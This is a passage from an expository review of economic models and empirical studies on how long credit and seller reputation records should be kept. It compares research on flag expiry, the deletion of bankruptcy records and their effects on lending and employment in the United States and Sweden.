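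The cutoff is also measured in sales, not years. If buyers demand a 99 per cent chance of good service, the cutoff is 100 sales, which a busy online shop might pass in a day. Passing it makes regular cheating possible, but Pei doesn't show that buyers and sellers will settle into that pattern, and they may stay in a better equilibrium. His result is a good reason to doubt that longer records always mean better behaviour, but it doesn't establish that a platform should show only its sellers' last three sales.

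### A stigma that matters once

Li and Lukyanov (2025) use an even shorter memory in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*. Each person plays twice, first when young, with an old partner, and then when old, with a young one. They have in mind someone like a junior professional who works with a senior from another firm and later becomes the senior on a new project. A young player who defects against a cooperating partner gets a stigma that only the next partner sees.

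A share *π* of the population is honest. Honest players cooperate with anyone whose record is clear and defect against anyone with a stigma. The others are strategic. They defect when they are old because they have no future to protect, but they might cooperate when they are young to enter old age with a clear record.

If both players cooperate, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets *b*, which is more than 1, and if both defect, both get 0. A strategic player who cooperates with a defector loses an amount *ℓ* between 0 and 1. This amount varies from player to player, and each player's *ℓ* is known only to that player.

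A strategic young player facing an old partner with a clear record has to consider two possibilities. If the partner is honest, cooperating earns 1 instead of *b* now, but it preserves a clear record. That record is worth *bq*, where *q* is the chance that the next young partner will cooperate. If the partner is strategic, he will defect, so cooperating costs *ℓ* and gains nothing, because defecting against a defector leaves no stigma. Writing *h* for the chance that the partner is honest, the young player cooperates if her loss *ℓ* is no greater than the cutoff

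*x* = *h*(1 − *b* + *bq*) / (1 − *h*),

which stays between 0 and 1. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *x* is also the share of strategic young players who cooperate with a clear partner. It in turn affects *h* and *q*. When more strategic players cooperate, a clear record is worth more, because the next partner is more likely to cooperate. But it is also weaker evidence of honesty, because more strategic players have one.

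Li and Lukyanov then let the system erase each new stigma with probability *ρ* before the next partner can see it. This reduces the value of staying clear from *bq* to (1 − *ρ*)*bq*, since a player who defects may end up with a clear record anyway. It also lowers *h*, because more of the old players with clear records are now strategic ones who defected and had their stigma erased. Both changes lower the cutoff. A lower cutoff reduces *q*, which makes a clear record worth even less.

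Because of this feedback, even a small amount of clearing can greatly reduce cooperation. When *b* = 1.5 and 40 per cent of the population is honest, 41 per cent of strategic young players cooperate with a clear partner if there is no clearing. If the system erases one stigma in ten, only 17 per cent do. Once it erases one in six, only the honest players still cooperate.

These numbers describe a stable equilibrium, meaning that if people's expectations shift a little, their responses bring them back to it. Li and Lukyanov prove that clearing lowers cooperation at every stable equilibrium where *x* lies strictly between 0 and 1.

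If the temptation is larger, there may be no such equilibrium. With *b* = 3 and a population that is 60 per cent honest, either all strategic young players cooperate or none do, depending on what people expect. Without clearing, they all cooperate if people expect more than about 24 per cent of them to do so. Erasing one stigma in ten raises that cutoff to about 76 per cent, which makes cooperation harder to reach.

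When clearing is certain, a player who defects always keeps her clear record. Against an honest partner, she gains *b* instead of 1 and suffers no later penalty. Against a strategic partner, she avoids the loss *ℓ*. Every strategic player therefore defects, whatever she expects others to do.

### Why the results differ

In all three models, a flag deters people only if those who see it have their own reasons to act on it. The models differ in where those reasons come from.

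| | Bhaskar and Thomas | Pei | Li and Lukyanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are some people always honest? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can bad luck or error produce a flag? | Yes | Only in an extension | No |
| What does a partner see? | Dated defaults, or one undated flag | Number of offences in the last *K* sales | One flag |
| What does a flag predict? | Repayment if about to expire, default if recent | Cheating, but less reliably in a long window | Certain defection |

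In Li and Lukyanov's model, partners are always willing to punish a stigmatised player, because she is strategic, in her last round and bound to defect. The model has no honest people with mistaken flags and no offenders who would behave well if trusted, so clearing a record can only do harm. The model therefore isolates the effect of clearing on deterrence, but it is a poor guide to whether records should expire. In the trader example, where mistakes occur, a permanent flag eventually shuts out every honest trader.

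Bhaskar and Thomas seem to disagree with Pei about the effect of keeping records longer. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, with an undated flag, a long enough retention period makes lenders more willing to refuse flagged borrowers, while in Pei's a longer window makes buyers less willing to refuse a seller who has cheated. The difference comes partly from whether partners can count past offences. Pei's seller can cheat once per window because buyers would react to a second offence. If buyers could see only whether he had cheated at all, and trusted him anyway, a second offence would not change how they treated him, and he would cheat all the time. They would then stop trusting him, so the pattern of cheating once per window could not last.

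The two models also differ in what people can do while flagged. Pei's seller still makes sales to wary buyers and can fill his window with good sales, although each one costs him money. If nobody lends to Bhaskar and Thomas's borrower, she can only wait, so her record gives no evidence of how she would behave now.

In these three models, people cannot edit their own records. According to Pei's *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), if a long-lived firm can easily erase its bad entries, even a small chance that it is dishonest can eliminate nearly all it would gain from a good reputation. The three models also treat a person's character as fixed, whereas in some models of lending and trade hidden quality changes over time.

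## Models of lending and trade: when forgetting lets people back in

A flag that deters cheating also shuts out people who failed through bad luck and people who have changed since. Economists have built two models of when letting these people back in is worth the loss of deterrence and information. Elul and Gottardi study borrowers who would work harder if they had a reputation to protect, and Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo study sellers whose quality changes over time. Both models provide an argument against permanent records of failure, but they support opposite policies on records of success.

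### Borrowers with nothing left to lose

In Elul and Gottardi's model, entrepreneurs have no savings, so each must borrow 1 every period to run a project. A successful project yields *R*. A failed one yields nothing, so the entrepreneur defaults and the law cancels her debt. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed. Risky ones succeed with probability *π*h if they work hard, which lowers their utility by *c*, and with a lower probability *π*l if they don't. Lenders see only the credit bureau's list of past successes and failures, not an entrepreneur's type or effort, and competition forces them to lend at the break-even rate.

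The paper's numerical example sets *R* = 3, *π*h = 0.43, *π*l = 0.3333 and *c* = 0.15. A risky entrepreneur who works hard produces 1.29 on average, which covers the loan and her effort and leaves a surplus of 0.14. If she doesn't, she produces on average slightly less than the 1 she borrowed.

Only risky entrepreneurs ever fail, so a single failure on file shows that an entrepreneur is risky. Even if she works hard, a lender must now ask for 1/0.43, or 2.33, to break even, which would leave her only 0.67 from a success. Hard work raises her chance of success by just under 10 percentage points. That gain is worth about 0.065 to her, less than the 0.15 cost of the effort, so she won't work hard. Lenders foresee this and refuse her. The prospect of future loans doesn't motivate her either, because lenders already know she is risky and another failure couldn't lower their opinion of her. She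 never borrows again, although society would gain 0.14 each period if she borrowed and worked hard.

Suppose instead that the bureau hides her failure, and that half of the borrowers with files like hers are safe. If the risky ones work, lenders break even by asking everyone to repay 1.40. She would then keep 1.60 from a success, which makes hard work worth 0.155 to her, so she works. She also once again has cheap future loans to lose. When the bureau keeps every failure on file, the fear of losing those loans makes risky borrowers work even if only 8.4 per cent of the pool is safe. If they cared only about the current loan, about 46 per cent would have to be safe.

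Elul and Gottardi represent forgetting by a probability *q*. The bureau erases each failure with that probability as soon as it happens, and leaves the file as if the loan had never existed. A risky borrower then works hard if

*c*/(*π*h − *π*l) ≤ *R* − *r* + *β*[*V*(success) − *qV*(now)].

Here *r* is what she must repay, *β* is the weight she gives to the next period, *V*(success) is the value of her future with one more success on file, and *V*(now) is its value with the file unchanged. A higher *q* makes failure less damaging to her, so she has less reason to avoid it. It also lets more people who are risky keep clean files, so lenders trust clean files less and charge the borrowers who have them more. But people who have failed get *V*(now) instead of nothing, and they can borrow at a rate low enough to make work worthwhile.

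### When some forgetting pays

The balance depends mainly on *c*, the cost of working hard. With the other numbers from the example, some forgetting always raises welfare if *c* is below about 0.095, because risky borrowers work hard whenever they get a loan. If *c* is above about 0.283, they never work hard, so every extra loan to them wastes money and the bureau should erase nothing.

At costs in between, such as the example's 0.15, the share of safe entrepreneurs matters. Some forgetting helps if this share is above 8.4 per cent, because risky borrowers then work from their first loan. Below that, they do not work until a success or two has improved their terms. Forgetting then adds wasteful early loans as well as productive later ones. It can still raise welfare if borrowers are patient, the early losses are small compared with the later gains, and the unproductive stage is short.

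In an example by Elul and Gottardi, 5 per cent of borrowers are safe. The best policy erases 63.5 per cent of failures, even though risky borrowers then need two successes, rather than one, before they start making an effort. The example's assumptions favour forgetting, though, because wasteful loans do society almost no harm. A project run without effort loses only 0.0001 on average, while one run with effort gains 0.14.

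Elul and Gottardi argue that erasing failures by lottery works much like erasing them after a fixed number of periods, with *β* raised to the power of that number taking the place of *q*. In the example, *β* is 0.95, so a *q* of 63.5 per cent corresponds to expiry after about nine periods. But a lottery has no expiry date for lenders to see, so it avoids the unravelling of exclusion that Bhaskar and Thomas found with dated records.

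If enough borrowers are safe, about 66 per cent in the example, the bureau should keep no record of failures. Elul and Gottardi fitted a simple version of the model to young Americans getting their first credit card, and estimated that 48 per cent were safe.

The case for forgetting depends on people sometimes failing through bad luck. If hard work guaranteed success, only people who hadn't worked would fail, and erasing their failures would never help. When Elul and Gottardi assume that safe entrepreneurs fail 5 per cent of the time, the best *q* rises from 0.635 to 0.69, because forgetting now helps some of them too.

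The model also assumes that safe borrowers need no incentive to behave well. They pay higher interest because risky borrowers share their pool, but they keep repaying, and this subsidy gives risky borrowers an incentive to work. If safe borrowers needed incentives too, the higher rate would weaken theirs. Opponents in Congress objected to this same subsidy. Elul and Gottardi count total surplus, so a safe borrower's higher interest payment offsets a risky borrower's lower one. Someone who cares who pays could accept the whole model and still oppose deletion. Chile's mass deletion in 2012 gave economists a chance to measure the cost to safe borrowers.

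Elul and Gottardi also compare the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in January 2007. More than 90 per cent limited how long bureaus could report bad information, and the few with no limit had less private credit relative to the size of their economies. This is weak support, since countries that never delete defaults may differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Why lenders would not forget on their own

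A lender could instead forgive a failure by lending to someone known to have failed. This fails in the example because the borrower would have to pay at least 2.33, and at that rate even the threat of permanent exclusion after another failure would not make her work. Forgetting succeeds because it hides her among safer borrowers, which lowers her rate.

No lender would choose to forget, however. A lender that sees the failure expects to lose money on the loan, so it refuses. If one lender promised to ignore old failures and charged everybody the pooled rate, its rivals could check the files and offer a lower rate to people with clean ones. The first lender would be left with the borrowers who had failed. Elul and Gottardi conclude that forgetting has to come from a law restricting what the bureau discloses.

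The argument applies to competing lenders who can all see the file, but it is weaker where one company controls the records and profits from the trade. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo consider a monopoly platform that charges sellers a fee on each sale. The platform can set the fee high enough to collect all the gains from trade, so it chooses the disclosure policy that makes those gains largest, which is also the best policy for society. Such a platform would hide old records without a law requiring it to, though its users would keep none of the benefit. The result doesn't cover competing platforms.

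A law that binds only the bureau may also achieve less in practice than in the model, because real lenders can keep their own records. According to Elul and Gottardi, these records would give lenders market power over their former customers and make a fresh start much harder.

### Sellers who change

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo leave effort out of their main model and let quality change by itself. A seller is either good or bad. At random moments, on average *ϕ* times a year, chance decides his quality afresh, and he comes out good with probability *μ*. If *π* is the probability that he is good now, then without new information it moves according to

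d*π*/d*t* = *ϕ*(*μ* − *π*).

The belief drifts towards the population average, and it drifts faster when quality changes more often. A buyer learns the seller's quality after buying and leaves a good or bad report for later buyers.

Suppose 40 per cent of sellers are good, so *μ* = 0.4. A good product is worth 2, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs the seller 1. A bad report lowers *π*, the probability that the seller is good, to zero. After *t* years without another sale, *π* has recovered to 0.4(1 − e^(−*ϕt*)), and the product's expected value to 0.8(1 − e^(−*ϕt*)). That value always stays below 0.8, so no buyer will pay enough to cover the seller's cost of 1. The seller may have become good again, but he can't show it without a sale.

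If records are permanent, every seller is eventually shut out, because even good ones sooner or later turn bad and sell a bad product. Trade therefore dies away, even if buyers knew everyone's quality at the start.

Elul and Gottardi mention the possibility that people change, but dismiss it, arguing that lenders would give old information less weight anyway. Buyers in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model do give old information less weight, and the market still fails. As a report ages, buyers come to see the seller as average, and in this model an average seller isn't worth buying from.

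For a seller with bad reports to trade again, a buyer would have to take a chance on him. That buyer would bear the likely loss, while later buyers would get most of the benefit of learning the seller's quality. Deleting old bad reports avoids this problem because buyers can no longer tell returning sellers from others they are willing to try.

How long should a bad report last? Suppose each seller has one chance to sell per year on average, his quality resets every five years on average, and the platform never shows good reports. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas then give these long-run results:

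| Bad reports last | Sellers without a visible report who are good | Sellers able to trade | Yearly gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Too few to sustain trade | None | 0 |
| 2 years | 64% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 5 years | 74% | 43% | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 78% | 31% | 0.18 |
| 30 years | 80% | 14% | 0.09 |
| For ever | – | Eventually none | 0 |

With a five-year limit, a seller whose bad report has just expired has a 25 per cent chance of being good. His product is worth about 0.50, and a buyer who knew his history would refuse it. But 74 per cent of all sellers without a visible report are good, so buyers will pay any of them 1.47. The returning sellers who are good can keep trading, while most of the others soon sell a bad product and drop out for another five years.

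If bad reports last less than about six months, so many bad sellers return that buyers stop trusting anyone. Keeping reports for a very long time keeps the pool of sellers good but excludes many who have improved. The best length is 4.8 years, which is similar to real credit rules only because of the numbers chosen here. If sellers have ten chances to sell per year instead of one, the best length falls to about a year and a half. Trial purchases are then more valuable, because a seller who turns out to be good can make many more sales before he changes.

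Good reports, by contrast, lower the average quality of the sellers without a report, because buyers no longer count sellers with a recent good report among them. If bad reports last 4.8 years, the platform can show good ones for at most about 15 months. If it shows them for longer, a product from a seller without a report is worth less than 1, and nobody buys it. Sellers whose bad reports have expired then can't restart, and neither can good sellers who have gone too long without a sale.

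Good reports also have more effect than bad ones shown for the same length of time. A seller with a good report can sell again and earn another before the first expires, so he may stay out of the unknown pool for much longer than 15 months. A bad report stops sales, so it expires without being replaced. Up to the 15-month limit, showing good reports affects prices but not who trades.

### The disagreement over good records

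Elul and Gottardi would erase defaults and keep repayments on file for ever. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo point out that this policy would make the market they model break down when average quality is low. In that case they recommend keeping defaults for a long time and deleting repayments quickly. Both proposals eventually remove defaults, so they differ more over how long to keep repayments.

In Elul and Gottardi's model, borrowers' types never change, so a longer run of repayments is stronger evidence that a borrower is safe. Each repayment also lowers her interest rate, which rewards the effort behind it. Deleting records of repayment would weaken that reward without improving the reputation of anyone who had failed.

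The effect of forgetting also depends on who else has no record. In Elul and Gottardi's model, entrepreneurs die and new ones replace them, so safe newcomers keep joining the pool to which forgotten defaulters return. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, sellers live forever, and those without records are mostly sellers whose records have expired. If the platform keeps good sellers marked as good for years, nobody replaces them in the pool of sellers without records.

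The models also differ in how good they assume the average stranger is. In Elul and Gottardi's model, forgetting helps little unless lenders will finance a newcomer with an empty file. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's warning about good records applies when the average unknown seller isn't worth buying from. If the average is high enough for buyers to accept strangers, trade can continue even when buyers know nothing about anyone's past, and the proof that good records must expire sooner than bad ones no longer holds.

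Sellers' effort seems to matter less to the dispute. In an extension, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo let sellers work to improve their chance of being good after the next change. Hiding good reports still works, provided the effort required is small enough.

So it makes sense to keep repayment records where first-time borrowers can already get loans. In riskier markets, where lenders refuse anyone without a good history, those records may help keep out newcomers and returning defaulters. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo therefore suggest that the French and New Zealand rules on credit records may be safer than the American or Australian ones. In 2008 eBay began to base its summary rating on the past year's feedback, and they criticise it for not considering different periods for praise and complaints. A right to have old information deleted on request would not produce such a difference, because people ask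 to remove bad entries and have no reason to remove good ones.

### When a good record lasts too long

Long good records can also weaken borrowers' effort. Vercammen (1995), in *Credit Bureau Policy and Sustainable Reputation Effects in Credit Markets*, argues that borrowers behave well partly to convince lenders that they are good risks. As credit histories lengthen, lenders learn which borrowers are good risks, and this motive fades. Limiting lenders' access to the history can preserve the motive.

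A borrower's reputation can quickly become so secure that a default barely damages it. Suppose, for illustration, that reliable borrowers repay 95 per cent of their loans and unreliable ones 80 per cent, and that lenders think a new borrower is equally likely to be either. If she defaults on her first loan, the probability that she is reliable falls from 50 to 20 per cent. After 40 repayments, a default lowers it only from 99.9 to 99.6 per cent, so she risks almost nothing. If lenders could see only her last five loans, the probability would be 70 per cent with no defaults and 33 per cent with one, so she would always have a reason to repay.

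In Elul and Gottardi's basic model, one failure proves that a borrower is risky, so those with the best files have the most to lose. Forgetting therefore helps borrowers with the worst files, whereas Vercammen's limits are meant to keep those with the best files making an effort. His result has a narrower basis because, according to Elul and Gottardi, it depends on an approximate solution to one simplified numerical example.

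A lasting mark of quality may also attract imitators. In *Market Screening with Limited Records* (Kaya and Roy, 2020), a seller's quality never changes, and buyers see only whether he made a sale in each of the last *k* periods. In one example, a good product is worth 1.4 and costs 1.2 to make, while a poor one is worth 1 and costs nothing. Buyers offer 1 to any seller who has sold in every visible period. A poor seller accepts, but a good one refuses because the price is below his cost. Buyers then take his missed sale as a sign of quality and pay him 1.4 until it drops off the record and he has to miss another.

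A longer record increases trade by letting the good seller pause less often, but it also makes his pauses more profitable for a poor seller to copy. A poor seller earns 1 per period by selling openly. If each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, copying the good seller would earn him an average of 0.99 with a three-period record and 1.06 with a four-period one. So from four periods on, some poor sellers copy, and buyers lower the price they pay after a pause. The good seller's average gain falls from 0.14 to 0.09, and it disappears with records of eight periods or more. Buyers gain nothing at any length and the poor seller always earns 1, so a three-period record is best overall.

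A longer record is sometimes better. If the good product were worth 1.1 and cost 1.05, copying would never be profitable, and the longest possible record would be best. The same can be true when sellers are less patient or more likely to leave the market. Kaya and Roy derive these results for one kind of equilibrium. When they allow another kind and compare one-period with two-period records, the longer record can still be better or worse, depending on how much more good quality is worth.

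## What happens to borrowers whose flag is removed

In Elul and Gottardi's model, a borrower whose failure disappears from her file gets a loan on good terms and then works harder to repay it. Several economists have tested parts of this by following credit files past the date a flag comes off. They agree that lenders respond quickly, but disagree about whether borrowers later have trouble repaying again and whether a clean file helps them find a job.

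### Ten-year-old bankruptcies

Musto used credit files from Experian on about 44,000 people who had a Chapter 7 bankruptcy on record in July 1994. He ranked their credit scores against those of people with no bankruptcy on file, so that someone at the 40th percentile scored higher than 40 per cent of that group. He compared the change in rank over the tenth year, when the flag came off, with the change in other years.

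| Percentile before the tenth year | Extra rise during it, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 10–20 | 1.1 |
| 20–30 | 3.2 |
| 30–40 | 10.0 |
| 40–50 | 19.3 |

The gains went mainly to people whose files were otherwise good. If a borrower has missed other payments since the bankruptcy, lenders still have reasons to refuse her after the flag is removed. The largest jump was also rare, because it occurred among those who started between the 40th and 50th percentiles, fewer than 4 per cent of the past bankrupts in the comparison.

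Card companies raised limits in line with borrowers' credit scores. People whose scores started between the 33rd and 50th percentiles gained about $1,800 in card limits in the tenth year. Those between the 17th and 33rd gained about $1,100 that year and another $1,600 in the next. About four in ten of those losing flags had lower scores, or too little recent activity to have a score, and they gained almost nothing.

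Musto followed 2,888 people who had lost their flags by April 1996 and compared them with 20,000 people who had no bankruptcy on file in 1994. He measured how each person's later outcomes differed from those predicted by their July 1994 score, which still took the bankruptcy into account. In April 1996 the former bankrupts scored 6 points higher than predicted, but by September 1997 they scored 8 points lower. They also owed about $8,200 more than predicted and were more likely to be at least 30 days behind on a payment. His estimate implies that someone who would otherwise have had a 10 per cent chance of being behind had a chance of about 12 per cent.

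Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse". When lenders learn something new about a borrower, they adjust how much they lend and at what price, and over time credit moves towards people who are likely to repay. Deleting a flag removes useful information. The borrower's score rises although she is no safer than the day before, lenders give her credit they would have refused if they had seen the full file, and some of it is not repaid. The jump in card limits also shows that card companies had no good substitute for the bureau's record, since deletion would have changed little if they had known about the bankruptcies from elsewhere.

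The evidence that lenders responded is much stronger than the evidence that borrowers' credit got worse. Musto measured the short-term effect by comparing past bankrupts with other past bankrupts, but measured the long-term effect by comparing them with people who had no bankruptcy on file. He allowed for the tendency of credit scores to drift back towards the average, but assumed the same drift in both groups. Past bankrupts with fairly good scores may slip back further than other people with the same scores, even if the flag stays. His monthly data cover only 96 people who lost flags. Their scores were 10 points lower than predicted after 18 months, but after two years the estimated shortfall was 6 points and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

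*The Marginal Propensity to Consume over the Business Cycle* (Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang, 2020) is a larger study of expired Chapter 7 flags that measures how much of their new credit people use. Its sample, described in a 2018 draft of the paper, contains more than 160,000 people whose flags came off between 2004 and 2011. In the year after removal, card limits rose by $778 and card balances by $290, so people borrowed about 37 cents of each extra dollar of credit. During the recession of 2007 to 2009, they borrowed 20 to 30 per cent more of each dollar than in the surrounding years. Gross and colleagues found no sign that this was due to changes in who was losing flags or how lenders responded, and they suggest that more people had run short of money and credit.

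### Comparing two kinds of bankruptcy

Everyone with a Chapter 7 bankruptcy loses the flag after about ten years, so it is hard to know how these borrowers would have done at that point with the flag still in place. For a better comparison, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2016), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, use Chapter 13 flags, which bureaus remove after seven years. They compare people who lost a Chapter 13 flag between 2002 and 2011 with Chapter 7 filers at the same stage, who still had three years to wait.

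People who choose Chapter 13 differ from those who choose Chapter 7. They are more likely to have a mortgage, for instance, because Chapter 13 can stop a foreclosure. But the two groups' scores moved in parallel during the years before the removal, as a difference-in-differences study requires. The comparison also separates the effect of removing the bankruptcy flag from the effect of deleting old missed payments, which drop off both groups' files at around seven years. A study that followed only Chapter 13 filers could confuse the two.

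In credit bureau data on about 300,000 people, Dobbie and colleagues found that scores rose by 9 points in the first year after the flag was removed, from an average of 594. By the third year only about 2 points of that gain remained, but the extra credit kept growing. After three years, card limits were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, an increase of nearly half, and card balances were $781 higher. Part of the fall in scores may come from the extra borrowing, because taking on new credit lowers a score.

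Flag removal also raised the share of people with a mortgage by 2 percentage points in the first year, from 41 per cent. The whole increase came from people who lost their flags between 2008 and 2011. Before the financial crisis, mortgage companies were lending to people with bad files, so removing a flag made no immediate difference. The value of a clean file therefore depends on how strict lenders are at the time. The mortgage estimates for later years are less reliable, because the two groups seem to have diverged for reasons unrelated to the flag.

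Expiry also matters for flags less serious than bankruptcy, such as charge-offs, which are debts that a lender has written off as a loss. *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) found that when bureaus deleted a charge-off after seven years, the borrower's score rose by about 15 points, and card limits and balances rose by roughly a fifth. When bureaus removed a bankruptcy flag, borrowing on newly opened cards rose, but total card borrowing showed no clear increase. The study had data on each file only once a year and no comparison group for these estimates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two chapters.

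### Do cleared borrowers get worse?

Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of the later decline that Musto found. Three years after their flags were removed, the Chapter 13 filers still had slightly higher scores than the comparison group. Dobbie and colleagues report that Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang found no long-run harm either, and suggest that Musto's result may be specific to its context.

Their comparison group is more convincing than Musto's because everyone in it had also been bankrupt. But a credit score only predicts whether someone will pay, while Musto's strongest evidence was that people had actually fallen behind on their payments.

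In a different test, Dobbie and colleagues matched people whose Chapter 13 flag had just disappeared with people who had never been bankrupt but now had the same credit score. Over the next three years, about 19 per cent of the never-bankrupt group missed a card payment. The rate was 5 percentage points higher among people with a hidden bankruptcy. About 23 per cent of people with a hidden bankruptcy missed a mortgage payment, compared with 12 per cent of the never-bankrupt group.

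A seven-year-old bankruptcy still helps a lender judge risk, even one who already has the borrower's credit score. This supports Musto's argument that deletion makes people look safer than they are. It doesn't settle whether the extra credit then makes them riskier, as Musto also argues, because they might have missed just as many payments if the flag had stayed. Musto's claim about lasting harm is plausible but poorly supported. There is also no good evidence for the more hopeful prediction that borrowers become more careful once they have a reputation to protect.

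### No effect on American jobs

Removing a bankruptcy flag had little measurable effect on employment, even though many American employers look at applicants' credit reports. Dobbie and colleagues tested campaigners' claim that a bad report keeps people out of work, using bankruptcy records linked to the tax records of about 3.5 million people. Before removal, 87.5 per cent of the Chapter 13 filers had wages from an employer. Three years after removal, the estimated effect on that share was a fall of 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.4 points. Earnings and self-employment hardly changed either.

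An average of zero could hide gains for some people, so the study also divided the sample into 384 groups by sex, race, age and state. After correcting for the number of tests, it found a significant effect in only one group, non-white women aged 40 or over in Rhode Island. With so many groups, this result is probably due to chance. People without jobs became slightly more likely to find one, but the job-finding rates of the two kinds of filer had already been diverging before the flags were removed.

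For comparison, Dobbie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Dobbie and Song that Chapter 13 protection itself raised employment by 6.8 percentage points over five years. That protection cancels debts and stops creditors from taking part of a person's wages. Forgiving these Americans' debts helped their employment far more than removing the record of their default did.

Dobbie and colleagues have softened the wording of their main finding over time. In October 2016 and again in June 2017, they reported a "precise zero effect" on employment and earnings. In the version published in 2020, they write of "economically small effects" instead, which is more careful because a study cannot show that an effect is exactly zero, only that it is too small to matter much.

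The explanation also changed between versions. The 2016 version said that employers have many other ways to judge applicants, and later versions add a test of whether the flag would be useful to employers. New hires with a hidden bankruptcy were about as likely to be in the same job three years later as similar new hires who had never been bankrupt. Staying in a job is a crude measure of doing it well, but this result contrasts sharply with the one for missed loan payments.

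Another American study, *The Impact of Consumer Credit Access on Employment, Earnings and Entrepreneurship* (Herkenhoff, Phillips and Cohen-Cole, 2016), found more change. It linked tax records to TransUnion files and found that people moved into self-employment after their flags were removed, and that those who did so borrowed and earned more. Dobbie and colleagues note that the study's overall effects on employment and earnings are also small, and that its estimates of moves in and out of work vary greatly with the statistical method.

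### A large effect in Sweden

Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, reached a very different conclusion about Sweden. Swedish bureaus used to delete arrears in a batch at the end of the year, so arrears from early in a year stayed visible longer than those from late in the year. On 1 October 2003, the bureaus began deleting each record of arrears exactly three years after the arrears arose. Someone who defaulted on 1 March 2000 carried the flag for three years and seven months, while someone who defaulted on 1 March 2001 carried it for three years.

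Bos and colleagues allowed for possible differences between people who defaulted in 2000 and in 2001, and between people who default in spring and in autumn. They took the gap between early and late defaulters in 2001, subtracted the same gap for 2000, and measured how the result changed once the flags had gone. This isolates the effect of a difference of about five and a half months in how long a flag stayed visible. The change was unexpected, so nobody could have timed a default to benefit from it.

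The sample was 15,232 people who had taken out a pawnshop loan and then gone at least 20 months without a new arrear. Those whose flags were removed sooner were about 3 percentage points more likely to have wages that year, and earned about $480 more. Scaled to a full year of visibility, the loss of wages is about $1,000, or 7 per cent of the group's average earnings. The loss of credit was only about a quarter as large. People whose flags remained were also more likely to turn to self-employment, apparently because they could not find a job. In the version published in 2018, Bos and colleagues attribute a fall of 3 percentage points in employment to an extra year of visibility, which is a smaller effect per month than the estimate above.

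Two checks make the result more believable. The effect was larger for people whose flags the reform had shortened by more months. It disappeared when Bos and colleagues repeated the analysis on people who defaulted in 2001 and 2002, all of whom faced the new rule.

There is good evidence that employment rose after deletion because employers could no longer see that a person had arrears, and not because borrowing became easier. A Swedish bank can see how many arrears an applicant has, but an employer can see only whether there are any. After deletion, credit rose only for people who had had many arrears, while employment rose about equally for those with many and those with few. So people with few arrears found work without gaining any credit to pay for a job search or a car repair.

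### Why the employment results differ

| | Dobbie and colleagues | Bos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 million Americans who completed a bankruptcy | 15,232 Swedish pawnshop borrowers |
| Had wages before removal | 87.5% | 79% |
| Age of the record at removal | 7 years | 3 years to 3 years 8 months |
| Comparison | Bankrupts whose flag stays until year ten | Defaulters before and after a surprise rule change |
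| Effect of removal on having wages | At most +0.4 points after three years | About +3 points in the first year |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the Swedish and American estimates. The Swedish estimate is much less precise, but the American sample is so large that an effect of 3 percentage points would have been obvious. Neither design has a clear flaw that would produce the gap, so the flags probably mean different things to employers in the two countries.

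Dobbie and colleagues argue that a bad credit record is a worse sign in Sweden than in the United States because it is rarer there. In surveys from just before or during the financial crisis, fewer than 1 per cent of Swedish households had a mortgage in arrears, and about the same share had another loan in arrears, while 21 per cent of American households were late on a debt. The surveys asked different questions, so the true gap may be smaller. An unpaid parking ticket can also lead to a flag in Sweden, so it is odd for employers to treat a flag as very damning, but an employer who sees only the flag cannot tell a parking ticket from ten unpaid loans.

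That lack of detail seems to be an important part of the explanation, because it means Swedish employers cannot discount an arrear for its age. An American bankruptcy is dated, and it is seven years old by the time the flag is removed, so an employer can see that the applicant has had years to recover.

American employers also tend to look at credit reports late in the hiring process. In a 2010 survey cited by Dobbie and colleagues, only 2 per cent of the employers who ran credit checks did so in the first round of screening, and 58 per cent waited until they had made an offer. By then they know a lot about the applicant. Four in five firms said they had hired someone with negative information in their credit report. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, one of the economists on the study, told Yale Alumni Magazine that a bankruptcy flag is "just not a big deal" to potential employers.

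The age of the American flags cannot fully explain why removing them did not measurably raise employment, though. Dobbie and colleagues also studied people with bankruptcies only four to six years old in states that banned most employer credit checks between 2007 and 2010. The bans did not measurably raise their employment either. This evidence is weaker, because the bans mostly coincided with a deep recession that hit some states harder than others.

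The people in the two studies also differ. In Sweden, the effect was almost entirely among people with no more than 11 years of schooling. Bos and colleagues suggest that employers rely on the flag when they have little else to judge an applicant by. The American tax records include sex, race and age but not education, so the average could hide a similar effect on less educated Americans. Because the average is so close to zero, that effect could be very large only if the group were small.

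The American result suggests that a flag harms job seekers less when employers can see what happened, when it happened and what the applicant has done since. It therefore doesn't show that the harm is small in a country where employers see little more than an undated mark.

### Effects outside the comparison

All of these studies compare people who have lost a flag with people who haven't yet lost one or never had one. If lenders know that some clean files hide old bankruptcies, they may charge everybody more, but the comparison would largely miss this because both groups would pay the increase. Similarly, a Swedish employer who hires someone with a newly clean file might otherwise have hired somebody else. In that case, total employment would rise by less than the 3-point gain in the cleared group implies, or not at all. Measuring these effects requires data on the whole market before and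 after a deletion.

The studies also cannot measure deterrence, because everyone who lost a flag had already defaulted. Musto speculates that the prospect of a clean file may encourage people to use credit carefully in the years after a bankruptcy, but may also make them more willing to file in the first place. The Swedish design is convincing because borrowers did not expect the change, but this also means that both groups had defaulted with the same expectations about how long the flag would last. Comparing them therefore cannot show whether people default more often when they expect a flag to expire sooner.

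## What deletion does to lenders, other borrowers and the incentive to repay

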